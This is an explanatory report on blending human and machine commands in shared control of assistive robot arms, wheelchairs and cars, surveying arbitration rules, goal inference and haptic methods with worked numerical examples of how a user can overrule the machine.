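# Blending Human and AI Control Instead of Handing It Over

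## Sharing control, handing it over, and giving advice

In shared control, a person and a computer operate a machine together, working on the same task at the same time. In one form, blending, the computer continuously combines the person's commands with its own, and the machine carries out the result. Alternatively, the person can hand the task to the computer and take it back when something goes wrong, or the computer can give advice and leave the acting to the person. Engineers have tried shared control in cars and surgical robots, but the most common application in recent work is assistive robotics, which includes robot arms, wheelchairs and similar devices for people with disabilities. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, of which 49 dealt with assistive robots.

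Suppose a woman with limited hand movement has a robot arm on her wheelchair and wants to use it to reach a cup. She could do this in at least four ways.

In teleoperation, the operator commands every movement. The gripper moves forward when she pushes the joystick forward and stops when she lets go. If it drifts to the left of the cup she is reaching for, only she can correct it.

Act mode uses a handoff, meaning that control switches between her and the arm. She picks the cup as the goal, and the arm fetches it alone while she watches. If it heads for the wrong object, she can stop it or take back the joystick.

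In advise mode, the computer works out a movement and shows it to her, for example as an on-screen line to the cup's handle. The arm stays still until she agrees.

In blending, she keeps pushing the joystick while the computer adjusts the gripper's path. The computer estimates from her first few pushes that she wants the cup and not the bowl beside it (engineers call this goal inference), and it bends the path toward the cup. A rough push in about the right direction then becomes an accurate reach. If she wanted the bowl, she pushes harder toward it and the path should bend back, but this depends on the arbitration, the rule that decides how much her commands and the computer's each count.

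*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-day study in the home of a man with complete quadriplegia, who controlled a one-armed wheeled robot. Fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes each picked up faint muscle signals from his paralyzed forearms, and software turned the signals into gestures and then into robot movements. He used the robot to drink, open doors, wipe surfaces, and position a tablet so that he could photograph an aquarium. The system is mostly teleoperation, but he could hand over some control by naming an object aloud and having the robot line itself up with it.

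### Why assistive robots needed something in between

A robot hand can move in three directions, turn in three ways, and open and close. That makes seven things to control, but a joystick can control only two or three at a time.

The usual fix is to divide the arm's movements into modes and let the user switch between them. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, describe how this works on the JACO, an arm that attaches to a wheelchair. Its three-axis joystick moves the hand through space in one mode, turns the wrist in another and works the fingers in a third. The researchers interviewed three people who used the arm every day, and all of them found changing modes difficult. Simple tasks such as eating took so many movements that the users often gave up and relied on a caregiver, and keeping track of the current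 mode took a lot of concentration.

Herlant and her coauthors then timed six able-bodied people using a similar arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. Changing modes took 17.4% of the time. People got no faster at switching over about half an hour, even though they switched more than 100 times on average. The sample was small, but the problem persists. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) still calls mode switching the current standard, and its eleven non-disabled participants switched about 11 times per trial when they used mode switching for kitchen tasks such as pouring cereal.

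Wang and colleagues also reduced the burden without guessing what the user wants, by changing the joystick mapping so that the hand travels in the direction it points. Mode switches fell to about 7 per trial, and the average time fell from 112 seconds to 77. Some of the burden therefore comes from badly chosen modes, and a blended system that outperforms those modes may do so only because the joystick layout was poor.

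There are several reasons not to automate the whole reach. Full automation works best where the surroundings are predictable and a failure does little harm. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) gives the conveyor belt as an example, and a kitchen table is much less predictable. The computer also may not know what the person wants. Some of Herlant's participants changed their minds in the middle of a movement about where to grab an object, and an arm that had fixed its plan at the start would have carried on with the old one. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) points out that people often want to keep a feeling of control even when automation is available.

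Blending reduces the second of these problems but doesn't remove it. The computer still has to guess the goal, and it can guess wrong while the person is steering. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes users who end up fighting the assistance when it works against their intentions. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) treats goal inference as central to the whole design, because accurate guesses make the help feel like an extension of the user's own will, while poor ones create a frustrating conflict. With blending, the woman reaching for her cup at least finds out about a wrong guess early, while her hand is on the joystick and she can still push back.

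### Where sharing ends and trading begins

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished sharing control from handing it over in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which dealt with remotely operated undersea machines. In their terms, a person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control, or hand it off, when they work on it at different times. The phrase "shared control" is slightly older. Hagenow and colleagues trace it to work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s.

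People have used the phrase loosely ever since. de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, complain that even specialists apply it to any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human matters. Many of those arrangements are handoffs, in which the automation does the task and the human monitors it. The phrase is used just as loosely in robot learning. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a paper on teaching robots by correcting them, notes that much of the earlier work called shared control is gated, meaning that either the human or the robot has control at any moment, and a rule or a switch decides which. One such system chooses according to how much the human's action differs from the robot's. A good result for "shared control" may therefore not be evidence about blending, so it's worth checking what the machine did with the human's command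 and its own.

Abbink and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, in which the human and the robot must interact "congruently in a perception-action cycle", meaning that both keep sensing and acting on the task together. Either must also be able to do the task alone under ideal circumstances. This definition excludes handoff, because the two take turns. It also excludes warnings and decision support, which help the person perceive or decide but do not act on the task. If the system beeps, for example, the person still has to notice the beep, work out what it means and move the gripper.

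The requirement that either side could do the task alone excludes some systems that look like shared control. Certain military aircraft are so unstable that they can fly only because a computer makes constant rapid corrections. The pilot and computer work at the same time, but de Winter and colleagues argue that they are doing different tasks, since the pilot could never do the computer's part. The requirement can still cover assistive robots, whose users often can't do the task unaided, because it only asks whether either side could do the task alone "under ideal circumstances". Abbink and colleagues explicitly include robotic prostheses and intelligent wheelchairs in the definition.

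Their definition also allows a person and machine to share a plan or decision, rather than only a movement, so long as they arrive at it jointly and the result can differ from what either would have produced alone. For example, a wheelchair and its user might decide together where to turn next. Control can therefore be shared even where there is no joystick or steering wheel.

For movements, much of the difference between these designs can be described by one number, the arbitration weight, which is the machine's share of the command that the robot executes. At 0 the person has full control (teleoperation), and at 1 the machine does. Blending can use any weight from 0 to 1 and can change it from moment to moment. Oh and colleagues point out that switching is all-or-nothing when the arbitration rule is a step, with the weight jumping straight from one end to the other. Handoff is therefore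 the special case of blending in which the weight is only ever 0 or 1. During a gated intervention, a correction in which the person has full control, the weight is 0.

Blending is guaranteed to do at least as well as handoff only if the arbitration rule chooses well, which includes setting the weight to 0 or 1 when that is best. Oh and colleagues warn that a mixture of two sensible commands can be worse than either of them. If the woman steers left around a bottle and the computer steers right around it, the average goes into the bottle.

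A single weight doesn't describe advice very well. The weight is 0 while a proposal is on the screen, and if the operator accepts the proposal, the weight goes to 1 while the arm carries out the movement, just as in a handoff. But with advice, she has judged the specific movement before it happens. A single weight also doesn't describe a system that divides the work by axis. In one project that *BlenDAgger* describes, the human moves the robot's arm while a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions, controls the fingers. Both act at once, and neither adjusts the other's command.

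It also matters whether the person can feel what the machine is doing. In haptic shared control, the machine applies force to the control itself, so a driver feels the steering wheel pull and can yield or resist. If the computer instead mixes its commands with the person's after they leave the joystick, the stick feels the same however much the computer has changed. Abbink and colleagues consider this a weakness because they think each side should directly perceive how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting to see where the arm goes.

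### Keeping control and catching mistakes

The usual argument for blending is that it keeps people in control. This could mean that it preserves their sense of agency, which is their experience of causing and controlling what happens, or their effective control, which is how far their commands determine the outcome, whatever they feel.

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, found that people can feel more in control when they actually have less control. They asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. The dot responded after a delay, and in half of the trials the computer helped without the students' knowledge by ignoring some of the key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. With delays of 400 milliseconds or more, the students rated their control higher in the trials with help, although the computer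 was ignoring many of their commands. With a delay of only 100 milliseconds, the help made no difference to the ratings. Wen and colleagues think that when people can't match each press to its effect, they judge their control by how well things are going.

A dot on a screen is very different from a robot arm, but the experiment shows that a high rating for control doesn't prove that the person had it. Both parts of agency matter to the woman with the cup, because her sense of agency may affect whether she keeps using the arm, and her effective control determines whether she can get the bowl when the computer has selected the cup as the target.

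The other common claim is that blending lets the person and the machine catch each other's errors. Abbink and colleagues speak of "mutually guiding and protecting roles". The machine can correct the person, as when her hand jerks and the gripper holds its course, or when the robot in Yang's study uses its laser sensor to avoid a collision. The person can also correct the machine. *Assistron* (2026) describes a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In one demonstration the robot worked by itself for more than half of the time, but the user had to step in to guide a pen over a red cup, and later to help the arm back away from a drawer so that it could reach a grape.

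These two kinds of correction conflict. Giving the machine a larger share of control reduces the effect of the person's slips on the arm, but it also reduces the effect of the person's corrections, because a computer that receives only the joystick input can't always tell them apart. An experiment in which the machine is always right will make a high weight for the machine look excellent, but it won't test what happens when the machine picks the wrong object.

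For many supporters, the purpose of blending control is to let the person correct the machine. De Winter and colleagues report that haptic shared control aims to keep people involved so that they can catch the automation's errors when it reaches its limits, not to improve performance. A person who has only been watching may have lost track of the situation by the time the machine needs help. Abbink and colleagues concede that handoff has an advantage too. If the machine can reliably predict when it will need a human and give enough warning, the person can attend to something else in the meantime, whereas with blending she has to keep her hand on the joystick.

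Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that solid evidence for shared control was missing. Researchers, themselves included, had mostly tested it in the conditions for which they had designed the robot, so the tests did not reveal the limits of shared control. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink disagree with one another about which design suits cars.

People who use AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in other software, now face a similar choice. Mostly they approve a step the agent proposes, interrupt it while it works, or take over and finish the job by hand. These are advise mode and act mode with handoff. Approving every step takes up much of the attention the agent was supposed to save, but users who let it run may notice a mistake only after it has caused damage. Blending would be a middle option, but it's unclear whether it can work in software, where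 some actions, such as moving a cursor, can be done partway and others, such as sending an email, can't.

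## How the person's and the machine's commands are combined

Many times a second, a blending controller reads the person's command, infers her goal, computes its own command, sets the arbitration weight and sends the blended command to the motors. Systems differ mostly in how they infer the goal and set the weight, and those choices determine what a person has to do to overrule the machine.

### One pass through the loop

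*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version for a joystick-controlled arm with a camera on its wrist. The camera records distance as well as color, so the software can turn each image into a cloud of points in space. It discards the points that belong to the table and walls. An off-the-shelf object detector counts the objects, and a clustering program sorts the remaining points into that many groups. The center of each group is a possible goal. Most earlier systems needed a list of goals in advance, but this one can find them even after someone moves the objects, as long as the detector counts them correctly.

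For each possible goal, the computer works out a step straight toward it and a confidence score. The score depends partly on how well that step agrees with the joystick command (a weighting of 0.3) and partly on how near the gripper is to the object (0.7). The machine's command is the step toward the goal with the highest score. Its share, α, rises with the score but never goes above 0.8. The arm then carries out the mixture:

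executed command = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × person's command

In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa proposed this kind of mixing, which they call policy blending, as a general description of robot assistance. They developed it further in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee point out in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (2013) that many older methods are particular choices of α. For example, if a robot takes over the grasp once the hand is close enough to the object, α jumps to 1 at that distance.

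Suppose the woman from the previous section pushes the joystick straight ahead, while the computer commands a move to the right at the same speed. With α = 0.25, the gripper moves 18 degrees to the right of her command. With α = 0.5 the angle is 45 degrees, and with α = 0.75 it is 72 degrees. The gripper also slows down, because commands in different directions partly cancel. It moves at 71% of full speed when α is 0.5 and at 79% in the other two cases. If the two commands pointed in opposite directions, the gripper would stop at α = 0.5, and at α = 0.75 it would move opposite to her command at half speed.

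When both commands have the same speed and point in opposite directions, the gripper moves the way the person wants only if α is below 0.5. A cap of 0.8 doesn't guarantee this. If α were at the cap while Belsare's arm headed for the wrong object, and she pushed straight away from it at full strength, the gripper would still move toward it at 60% of full speed. She can override the machine because pushing away lowers the object's confidence score, and α falls with it. The score can reach 1.0 when she pushes toward the object, but it can't exceed 0.4 when she pushes straight away, however near the gripper is.

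### Inferring the goal from the path so far

Belsare's score uses only the current push and the current position. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, use the whole path and assume that people move fairly efficiently toward what they want. For each possible goal, the computer adds the effort of the path so far to the effort of the best way to finish from here, then subtracts the effort of the best path from the start. The result is the effort she has wasted if that is her goal. A simple measure of effort, the sum of the squared speeds along the path, worked well in practice.

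The computer turns extra costs into probabilities like this:

probability of a goal ∝ prior probability × exp(−k × extra cost)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The prior is how likely the goal was before she moved, and k sets how strongly wasted effort counts against a goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's own formula has k = 1.

Suppose there are two cups, both equally likely at first. Her path so far has an extra cost of 0.2 if she is going for cup A and 1.0 if she is going for cup B. With k = 2, cup A gets exp(−0.4), or 0.67, and cup B gets exp(−2), or 0.14. Scaling these to sum to 1 gives probabilities of about 0.83 and 0.17. One simple rule for turning the 0.83 into a weight increases α linearly from 0, when the leading goal has a probability of 0.5, to 1, when the goal is certain. This gives α ≈ 0.66, so the machine already supplies about two thirds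 of the command.

That number depends heavily on choices the woman never sees. With k = 1, the same movement gives cup A a probability of 0.69 and the machine a weight of only 0.38. If k stays at 2 but the computer's prior for cup B is 0.8, perhaps because she usually drinks from it, cup A's probability is 0.55 and the machine's weight is about 0.11.

If she wanted cup B all along, she can overrule the machine by steering toward it. Her movement adds to the extra cost of cup A. She has to work against the machine until the two costs are equal, when α reaches 0 and she has full control. If she keeps going, the machine starts helping her toward cup B.

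How long this takes depends on the evidence the computer uses. If it uses only her joystick commands, only she can change its estimate. If it uses the gripper's actual path, the machine's own pull toward cup A makes cup A look more likely. The nearness part of Belsare's score has this problem, because it raises the score of the wrong object as the arm drifts toward it.

People also move in different ways. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some users head directly for an object while others moved along one direction at a time, and some went over obstacles while others went around. An indirect path can make the robot much less likely to predict the object the user wants. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest letting the robot learn each user's style as she works, but if it pushes hard toward the wrong goal while it is learning, the examples it learns from will include her struggle against it.

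Once the computer has picked a goal, it must choose a movement toward it. Many robot planners compute a path at the start and steer back to it after any deviation. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, argue that this makes no sense in shared control, where the deviations are the person's commands. Their controller can produce a sensible movement from wherever the person has put the robot's hand. The movement should also be predictable. Some common planners search randomly and take a different route each time, so Dragan and Srinivasa prefer efficient, repeatable movements that a user can learn to recognize.

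### Ways of setting the weight

The simplest choice is a fixed weight, but a value that works well in one situation can work badly in another, even if little has changed. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, simulated a robot that followed a recorded path and an operator who steered away whenever an obstacle came too close. Maeda tried eleven weights from 0 to 1 on the robot's command and looked for the highest one at which the operator could still avoid a collision. It was 0.1 for one position of the obstacle and 0.6 after the obstacle moved, so a weight tuned for the second position would have led to collisions in the first.

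With a fixed weight, the user's tenth push counts only as much as her first. If the machine's weight, α, is above 0.5 and the machine is moving at full speed the wrong way, she can't turn it around, however long she keeps pushing.

Maeda's own method sets no explicit weight between the operator's commands and the machine's. The machine's movement acts like a spring that pulls the robot toward the goal from wherever it is. One version adds the operator's commands to this pull. In another, the pull stops as soon as the operator touches the controls and resumes from the new position when they let go. This second version makes the machine easy to overrule, but it hands control back and forth quickly instead of blending the commands.

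A system can set α according to its confidence in its prediction instead of fixing it in advance. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) measures confidence as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. It compares two ways of turning confidence into a weight. A "timid" weight grows with confidence and then levels off below 1, so the user always keeps some control. An "aggressive" weight gives the machine full control as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

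With the aggressive weight, the user's command has no effect above the threshold. Users in Dragan and Srinivasa's setup could still overrule the machine because they controlled the robot by moving their own arms in front of a camera, and the computer measured d from their pose. They could lower its confidence by reaching toward a different object. A joystick user can't do this if the controller measures d from the gripper, because once the machine has full control, it alone moves the gripper and its confidence only rises.

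Gopinath and colleagues let the user choose how much the machine helps. The weight given to the machine's command also depends on confidence, but three settings shape the curve: the confidence at which help begins, the confidence at which it stops increasing, and the maximum weight. The user says "more" or "less", and an operator changes several settings at once, at first by 0.1 each. "A little more" changes them by half as much. If the user asks for more and then immediately for less, the steps shrink so that the settings don't swing back and forth.

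For example, suppose help begins at a confidence of 0.2, levels off at 0.8 and has a maximum weight of 0.7. At a confidence of 0.5, α is 0.35. After one request for "more", help begins at 0.1 and levels off at 0.7, with a maximum of 0.8, and α at the same confidence is 0.53. A user who keeps asking for less can bring the maximum down to 0, which is plain teleoperation. But in this version she could change the settings only between tasks, so in the middle of a reach she still had to overrule the machine with the joystick.

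The weight can also adapt to the user's skill. Atan, Bharadwaj and Jiang (2024), in *Assistive Control of Robot Arms via Adaptive Shared Autonomy*, rate every keypress. A press is correct if it moves the gripper closer to the goal and fast if it comes within a tenth of a second. The user's skill score is 1 for a correct, fast press, 0.75 for correct but slow, 0.5 for wrong but fast and 0.25 for wrong and slow. A quick search also looks for the mixture that would bring the gripper closest to the goal. The user's share is the average of her skill score and the share that the search gives her. The paper's weight is the user's share, so α here is 1 minus that value. A correct, fast press therefore keeps α at 0.5 or below, while a wrong, slow one can raise it to about 0.88.

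This rule makes sense for a beginner who presses the wrong key, but it works badly for someone trying to correct the machine, because the system treats its stored goal as hers. If that goal is the wrong cup, every press toward the right one counts as a mistake and can give the machine more control. She can regain a little control by pressing faster, since a fast "mistake" scores higher than a slow one, but the most reliable way to overrule this controller is to change its stored goal.

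The weight can also be learned from past interactions. *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019) describes a system that works out which weight would have been best at each moment of those interactions, then trains a neural network to predict it from the information available to the controller at the time. The network can keep learning from new users. Whether it gives people more control when they resist will depend on how often its training data include people resisting for good reason.

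All of these schemes can also set a separate weight for each direction of movement. Gopinath and colleagues mention wheelchairs on which the user controls the speed and the computer controls the heading, and robot arms on which the user controls the height and the computer the horizontal position. Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that keeps a cylinder at the right angle while a person pushes it into a socket. In these cases α is 0 for some directions and 1 for others. The machine can't overrule the person in the directions she controls, and she can overrule it in the others only if the designer adds a switch. Having no switch may be fine when a cylinder fits its socket at only one angle, but it is more of a problem when the computer is steering a wheelchair toward the wrong door.

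### When the machine knows the goal but can't do the task

Most confidence-based rules ask only whether the machine has understood the person. But a robot can be sure that she wants the cup and still be bad at picking up that kind of cup. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, try to account for both. In this report's notation, their rule is

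α = σ[5 × (g × r − 0.40) − δ]

Here g is confidence in the person's goal, r is confidence in the robot's ability, and δ is the disagreement between the two commands, from 0 when they point the same way to 1 when they are opposite. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the rule multiplies g by r, the machine gets a large share only when both are high.

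Du and colleagues estimate the goal with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text. The model scores each instruction on a fixed list, such as putting the blue block in the bin, by how well the instruction fits what the camera shows. A filter then combines the new scores with earlier ones to keep the estimate steady. In one recording, the filter cut the number of switches between goals from 24 to 2.

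To estimate ability, they use the vision-language-action model that produces the robot's movements. They generate four alternative movements for the same situation and check how much the movements differ and how jerky they are. If the four are similar and smooth, r is high. This is a reasonable sign of whether the situation resembles those the model was trained on, though a model could produce four similar movements that all miss the cup.

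With g and r both at 0.9 and no disagreement, α is about 0.89. If r falls to 0.2, α drops to 0.25, even though the computer's confidence in the goal hasn't changed. The rule is designed for this case. Disagreement affects α much less. If the person pushes in exactly the opposite direction while g and r are 0.9, α falls only to 0.74, so the machine's command still outweighs the person's. Disagreement can lower α by at most about 0.25, whatever the values of g and r.

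To overrule this controller, the person therefore has to change its estimate of her goal, and the filter slows that down. The filter assumes a 90% chance that her goal stays the same between updates and a 2.5% chance that it changes to each of the four other instructions. If the computer were certain of one goal, a single new image would have to favor another by 36 to 1 to change the estimate. Weaker evidence can also change it if it continues over several images. The filter protects her from sudden wrong guesses but delays the response when she changes her mind.

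### Sharing control through forces

In haptic shared control, the steering wheel or joystick responds to the sum of the person's and the machine's forces, and its position goes to the vehicle or robot as the command. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, used this rule for a motor on the steering wheel of a driving simulator:

motor torque = stiffness × (machine's angle − actual angle) + a term that grows while the difference lasts

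The first part behaves like a spring that pulls the wheel toward the angle the computer has chosen. The spring's stiffness determines how hard the driver has to push to hold the wheel at a different angle. Holding it 10 degrees from the computer's angle takes 2 newton-meters if the stiffness is 0.2 newton-meters per degree, and 10 newton-meters if the stiffness is 1 newton-meter per degree.

Suppose the driver's arms act like a spring too, pulling toward the angle she wants. When the two springs balance, and leaving out the term that grows, the wheel settles at an average of the two angles in which the machine's share is

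α = machine's stiffness / (machine's stiffness + driver's stiffness)

If both are equally stiff, α is 0.5. If she grips harder and tenses her arms until they are three times as stiff, α falls to 0.25. The result is still a kind of average, but she can change the weight immediately with her muscles, and the computer doesn't have to work out why. As Bhardwaj and colleagues describe it, the driver tightens her grip to take over and relaxes, with her hands still on the wheel, to let the machine steer.

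Because of the growing term, the motor pulls harder the longer the driver holds the wheel away from the machine's angle. In this simulator, however, the computer made a new plan every 0.3 seconds, starting from the wheel's actual angle, so if the driver steered around an obstacle on the left, the next plan could take that into account. When the machine's plan doesn't adapt, the driver has to keep steering against it. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018) designed a different controller to address this problem in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*.

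Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, call the stiffness the "level of haptic authority". A stiffer system keeps the car closer to the machine's path but is harder to overrule. Designers had mostly picked the level by trial and error. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, vary it according to how soon the car would cross a lane line.

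The 2011 paper also gives a condition for keeping the human in charge: the machine's force should never exceed the greatest force the human can produce. That limit leaves plenty of room for a healthy driver but may leave very little for a woman with limited hand movement. A force strong enough to guide her hand might also be too strong for her to resist, so an assistive joystick would need a limit set for her rather than for an average adult.

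### Helping before the goal is clear

In the two-cup example, the confidence-based rule has the machine do nothing while both cups are equally likely targets. That's cautious, but often wasteful. If both cups are on the far side of the table, the gripper has to go forward either way.

Javdani and colleagues use a method called hindsight optimization to give help at this stage. As Maeda explains, they treat the person's goal as a hidden part of the situation, which the computer can only estimate. Planning for every way that estimate might change would take too long, so the method assumes that the true goal will become known right after the next step. For each movement the arm could make now, the computer calculates the total penalty for finishing the task from there, first for cup A and then for cup B. It averages the two penalties, weighting each by the current probability of that goal, and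 picks the movement with the lowest average.

In a simple example, the cups are equally far away, one 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the other 30 degrees to the right, and the cost is the remaining distance. When both cups are equally likely, the best step is straight ahead. It brings the gripper closer to each cup by about 87% of the step's length, so little progress is lost whichever one she wants. When the probability of the left-hand cup rises to 0.83, the best step points about 21 degrees to the left, and this angle approaches 30 degrees as the computer becomes certain. The computer therefore starts helping before it has chosen a cup, and its help gradually becomes more specific.

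The drawback of this shortcut is that the method never controls the arm just to learn more about the goal, for example by pausing where the person would have to reveal her choice, because it assumes that it will soon find out the goal anyway.

The person overrules this kind of help mainly by changing the probabilities. When she steers to the right, the right-hand cup becomes more likely and the machine's movement turns with her. The designer can also add a penalty for moving differently from her command, which makes the machine yield sooner. Neither helps much if her goal isn't on the list, such as pushing both cups out of the way to reach a spoon. The probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 1, so the machine will keep helping her toward the cups.

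### Editing the person's command

*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs no list of goals. It uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the computer adds random noise to examples of good robot movements, and the network learns to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new movement that resembles the examples.

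But pure noise contains no information about what the person wants, so Yoneda and colleagues start from her command and add only some noise. If the setting keeps 80% of her command, the noisy version is 0.8 times the command plus 0.6 times a random number (the squares of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1). The network then removes the noise in small steps, taking the robot's current situation into account, and produces a movement close to hers that looks more like the examples. If the examples include landings at several places, the resulting movement should bring her toward one that fits her command.

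The amount of noise takes the place of α. Yoneda and colleagues call it the forward diffusion ratio, γ, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The robot does exactly what the person commanded when γ is 0, while at 1 the command has no effect and the robot does something typical of the training examples, whether or not the person wanted it. Between these values, a higher γ corrects more of the person's mistakes but also overrides more of what they intended.

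There is also a mathematical limit on how far the result can be from her command. With probability at least 1 − δ,

squared distance ≤ s² × (K × s² + n + 2√(−n ln δ) − 2 ln δ)

where s is the noise level at the point where the controller stops adding noise, n is how many numbers make up the command, and K is a bound on the network's output. The formula shows that less noise means a tighter limit, but the limit isn't very tight. Take a joystick command with two numbers and a full-strength length of 1, and ask for 95% certainty. Even without the K term, the result can differ from the command by 0.36 when s is 0.1. When s is 0.3, the limit is 1.08, more than the whole command, and it no longer guarantees that the robot moves in roughly the right direction.

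A user can easily overrule the model if she wants something that the examples cover, because her command selects among them. If she wants to do something new, such as deliberately bumping a stuck drawer to free it, the model will shift her command toward movements in the examples every time. Repeating the command won't change the model, so she needs a way to turn γ down. But Yoneda and colleagues need only examples of good behavior for training, not a model of the user or a score for good performance.

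Removing noise step by step is slow for a robot that has to respond many times a second. *FlashBack* (2025) instead uses a consistency model, a related network that can remove the noise in one or a few steps, so the assistance can run in real time.

### Steering a pretrained robot model

The vision-language-action models used in robotics can already do many tasks without help, but they often fail when an object is in an unusual place. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets a person correct such a model while it works, without retraining it or looking inside it. The model proposes a movement, the person may give a command with a gamepad, and a small program combines the two.

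Each movement consists of seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The blending equation applies to the first six. When the person does nothing, α is 1 and the model has full control. When she moves the stick, one of three rules determines α.

Under the takeover rule, α drops to 0 as soon as she moves the stick and returns to 1 when she lets go. This is a gated intervention with the stick as the switch, and of the three rules, it makes the model easiest to overrule. Under equal blending, α is 0.5 whenever she moves the stick. If she and the model push equally hard in opposite directions, the arm stays still, and she can't undo what the model is doing until it changes direction.

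The third rule bases α on how closely the two commands agree. It sets α = σ(6 cos θ), where θ is the angle between the commands and σ is the same squeezing function as before. α is about 0.002 when the commands are opposite, 0.5 when they are perpendicular, and nearly 1 when they agree. Pushing against the model therefore gives her almost full control, so she can overrule it without the computer having to infer her goal.

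Small corrections, however, have almost no effect, because the rule treats a small difference as agreement. If she pushes in a direction 30 degrees from the model's, α is about 0.994, and the hand turns toward her command by less than a fifth of a degree. To move the gripper slightly to the left of where the model is taking it, she would have to push much further left than she wants to go, or even backward, and then let go at the right moment.

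Under all three rules, the model regains full control as soon as the person releases the stick. Zhou and colleagues rely on this. She moves the arm out of trouble to a place from which the model can carry on, and the model replans from there about two or three times a second. This works well if the model had the right task but got stuck. If the model was reaching for the wrong cup, it may go back to that cup, and she'll have to steer until the right cup is the obvious one to grasp.

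The gripper is either open or closed, so averaging the two commands makes no sense. Zhou and colleagues give the person a button that switches the gripper and temporarily blocks the model from switching it back. The block lasts five seconds on the real robot, while in simulation it lasts until the model has made two attempts to switch the gripper. Without the block, the model could reopen the gripper a fraction of a second after the person closed it around a cup.

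## What theory shows about averaging two commands

Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the woman's cup. To clear the bottle, the gripper must pass at least 6 cm to either side of its center. She steers to pass 10 cm to the left, and the computer steers to pass 10 cm to the right. Either command alone is safe, but with an arbitration weight of 0.5 the gripper goes straight into the bottle.

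Adjusting the weight doesn't help much. At weight α the gripper passes 10 × (2α − 1) cm to the right of center, so it hits the bottle at every weight between 0.2 and 0.8. It gets past only when either the human or the AI has nearly all the control, which is close to a handoff.

Averaging two safe commands is safe at any weight if every point between them is also safe. This is always true when the set of safe commands is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. Speeds below a limit form a convex set, because the average of two such speeds is also below the limit. Obstacles can make the set of safe paths non-convex, so the average of two safe paths can hit an obstacle. The condition has to hold for the whole paths that follow from the commands, because a small step toward a distant obstacle does no harm by itself.

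A real user can see the gripper heading for the bottle and steer harder. But if the computer also steers harder the other way, the sideways parts of the two commands keep canceling out.

### Averaging as a special case of a joint choice

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, worked out what a controller has to assume for averaging to be the right choice. The analysis starts from a more general method, designed for machines such as wheelchairs in crowds. The computer considers many combinations of a path the person might want, a path the machine could take and the paths of people nearby. It scores each combination like this:

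score = agreement between person and machine × probability of the person's path × probability of the machine's and the crowd's paths

Safe, efficient machine paths get a high probability. The agreement between the machine's path, r, and the person's path, h, is exp(−(r − h)²/2γ), which falls as the two paths move apart. The designer chooses γ, and a small γ keeps the machine's path close to the person's. The machine then follows its path from the highest-scoring combination.

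This method turns into ordinary blending under two restrictions. The computer must take the person's input literally, as if she couldn't have meant anything else. It must also reduce the machine's options to a single bell curve, with its peak at the machine's favorite path, m, and a variance of v. The score of a path r is then

exp(−(r − h)²/2γ) × exp(−(r − m)²/2v)

The highest score comes from the path with the smallest value of (r − h)²/γ + (r − m)²/v. At the minimum the slope is zero, so (r − h)/γ + (r − m)/v = 0. Solving for r gives

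r = (v × h + γ × m)/(γ + v)

This is a weighted average in which the machine's share is

α = γ/(γ + v)

The machine gets more weight when its path has little room for error (small v), and the person gets more when the designer ties the machine closely to her (small γ). The formula is the same as for two springs pulling on a steering wheel, with stiffnesses 1/v and 1/γ. It doesn't determine which weight a designer should use, because any weight between 0 and 1 fits some pair of variances.

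In the bottle example, h is −10 cm and m is +10 cm. With γ = 12 and v = 4, α is 0.75 and the gripper passes 5 cm to the right of center, so it hits the bottle.

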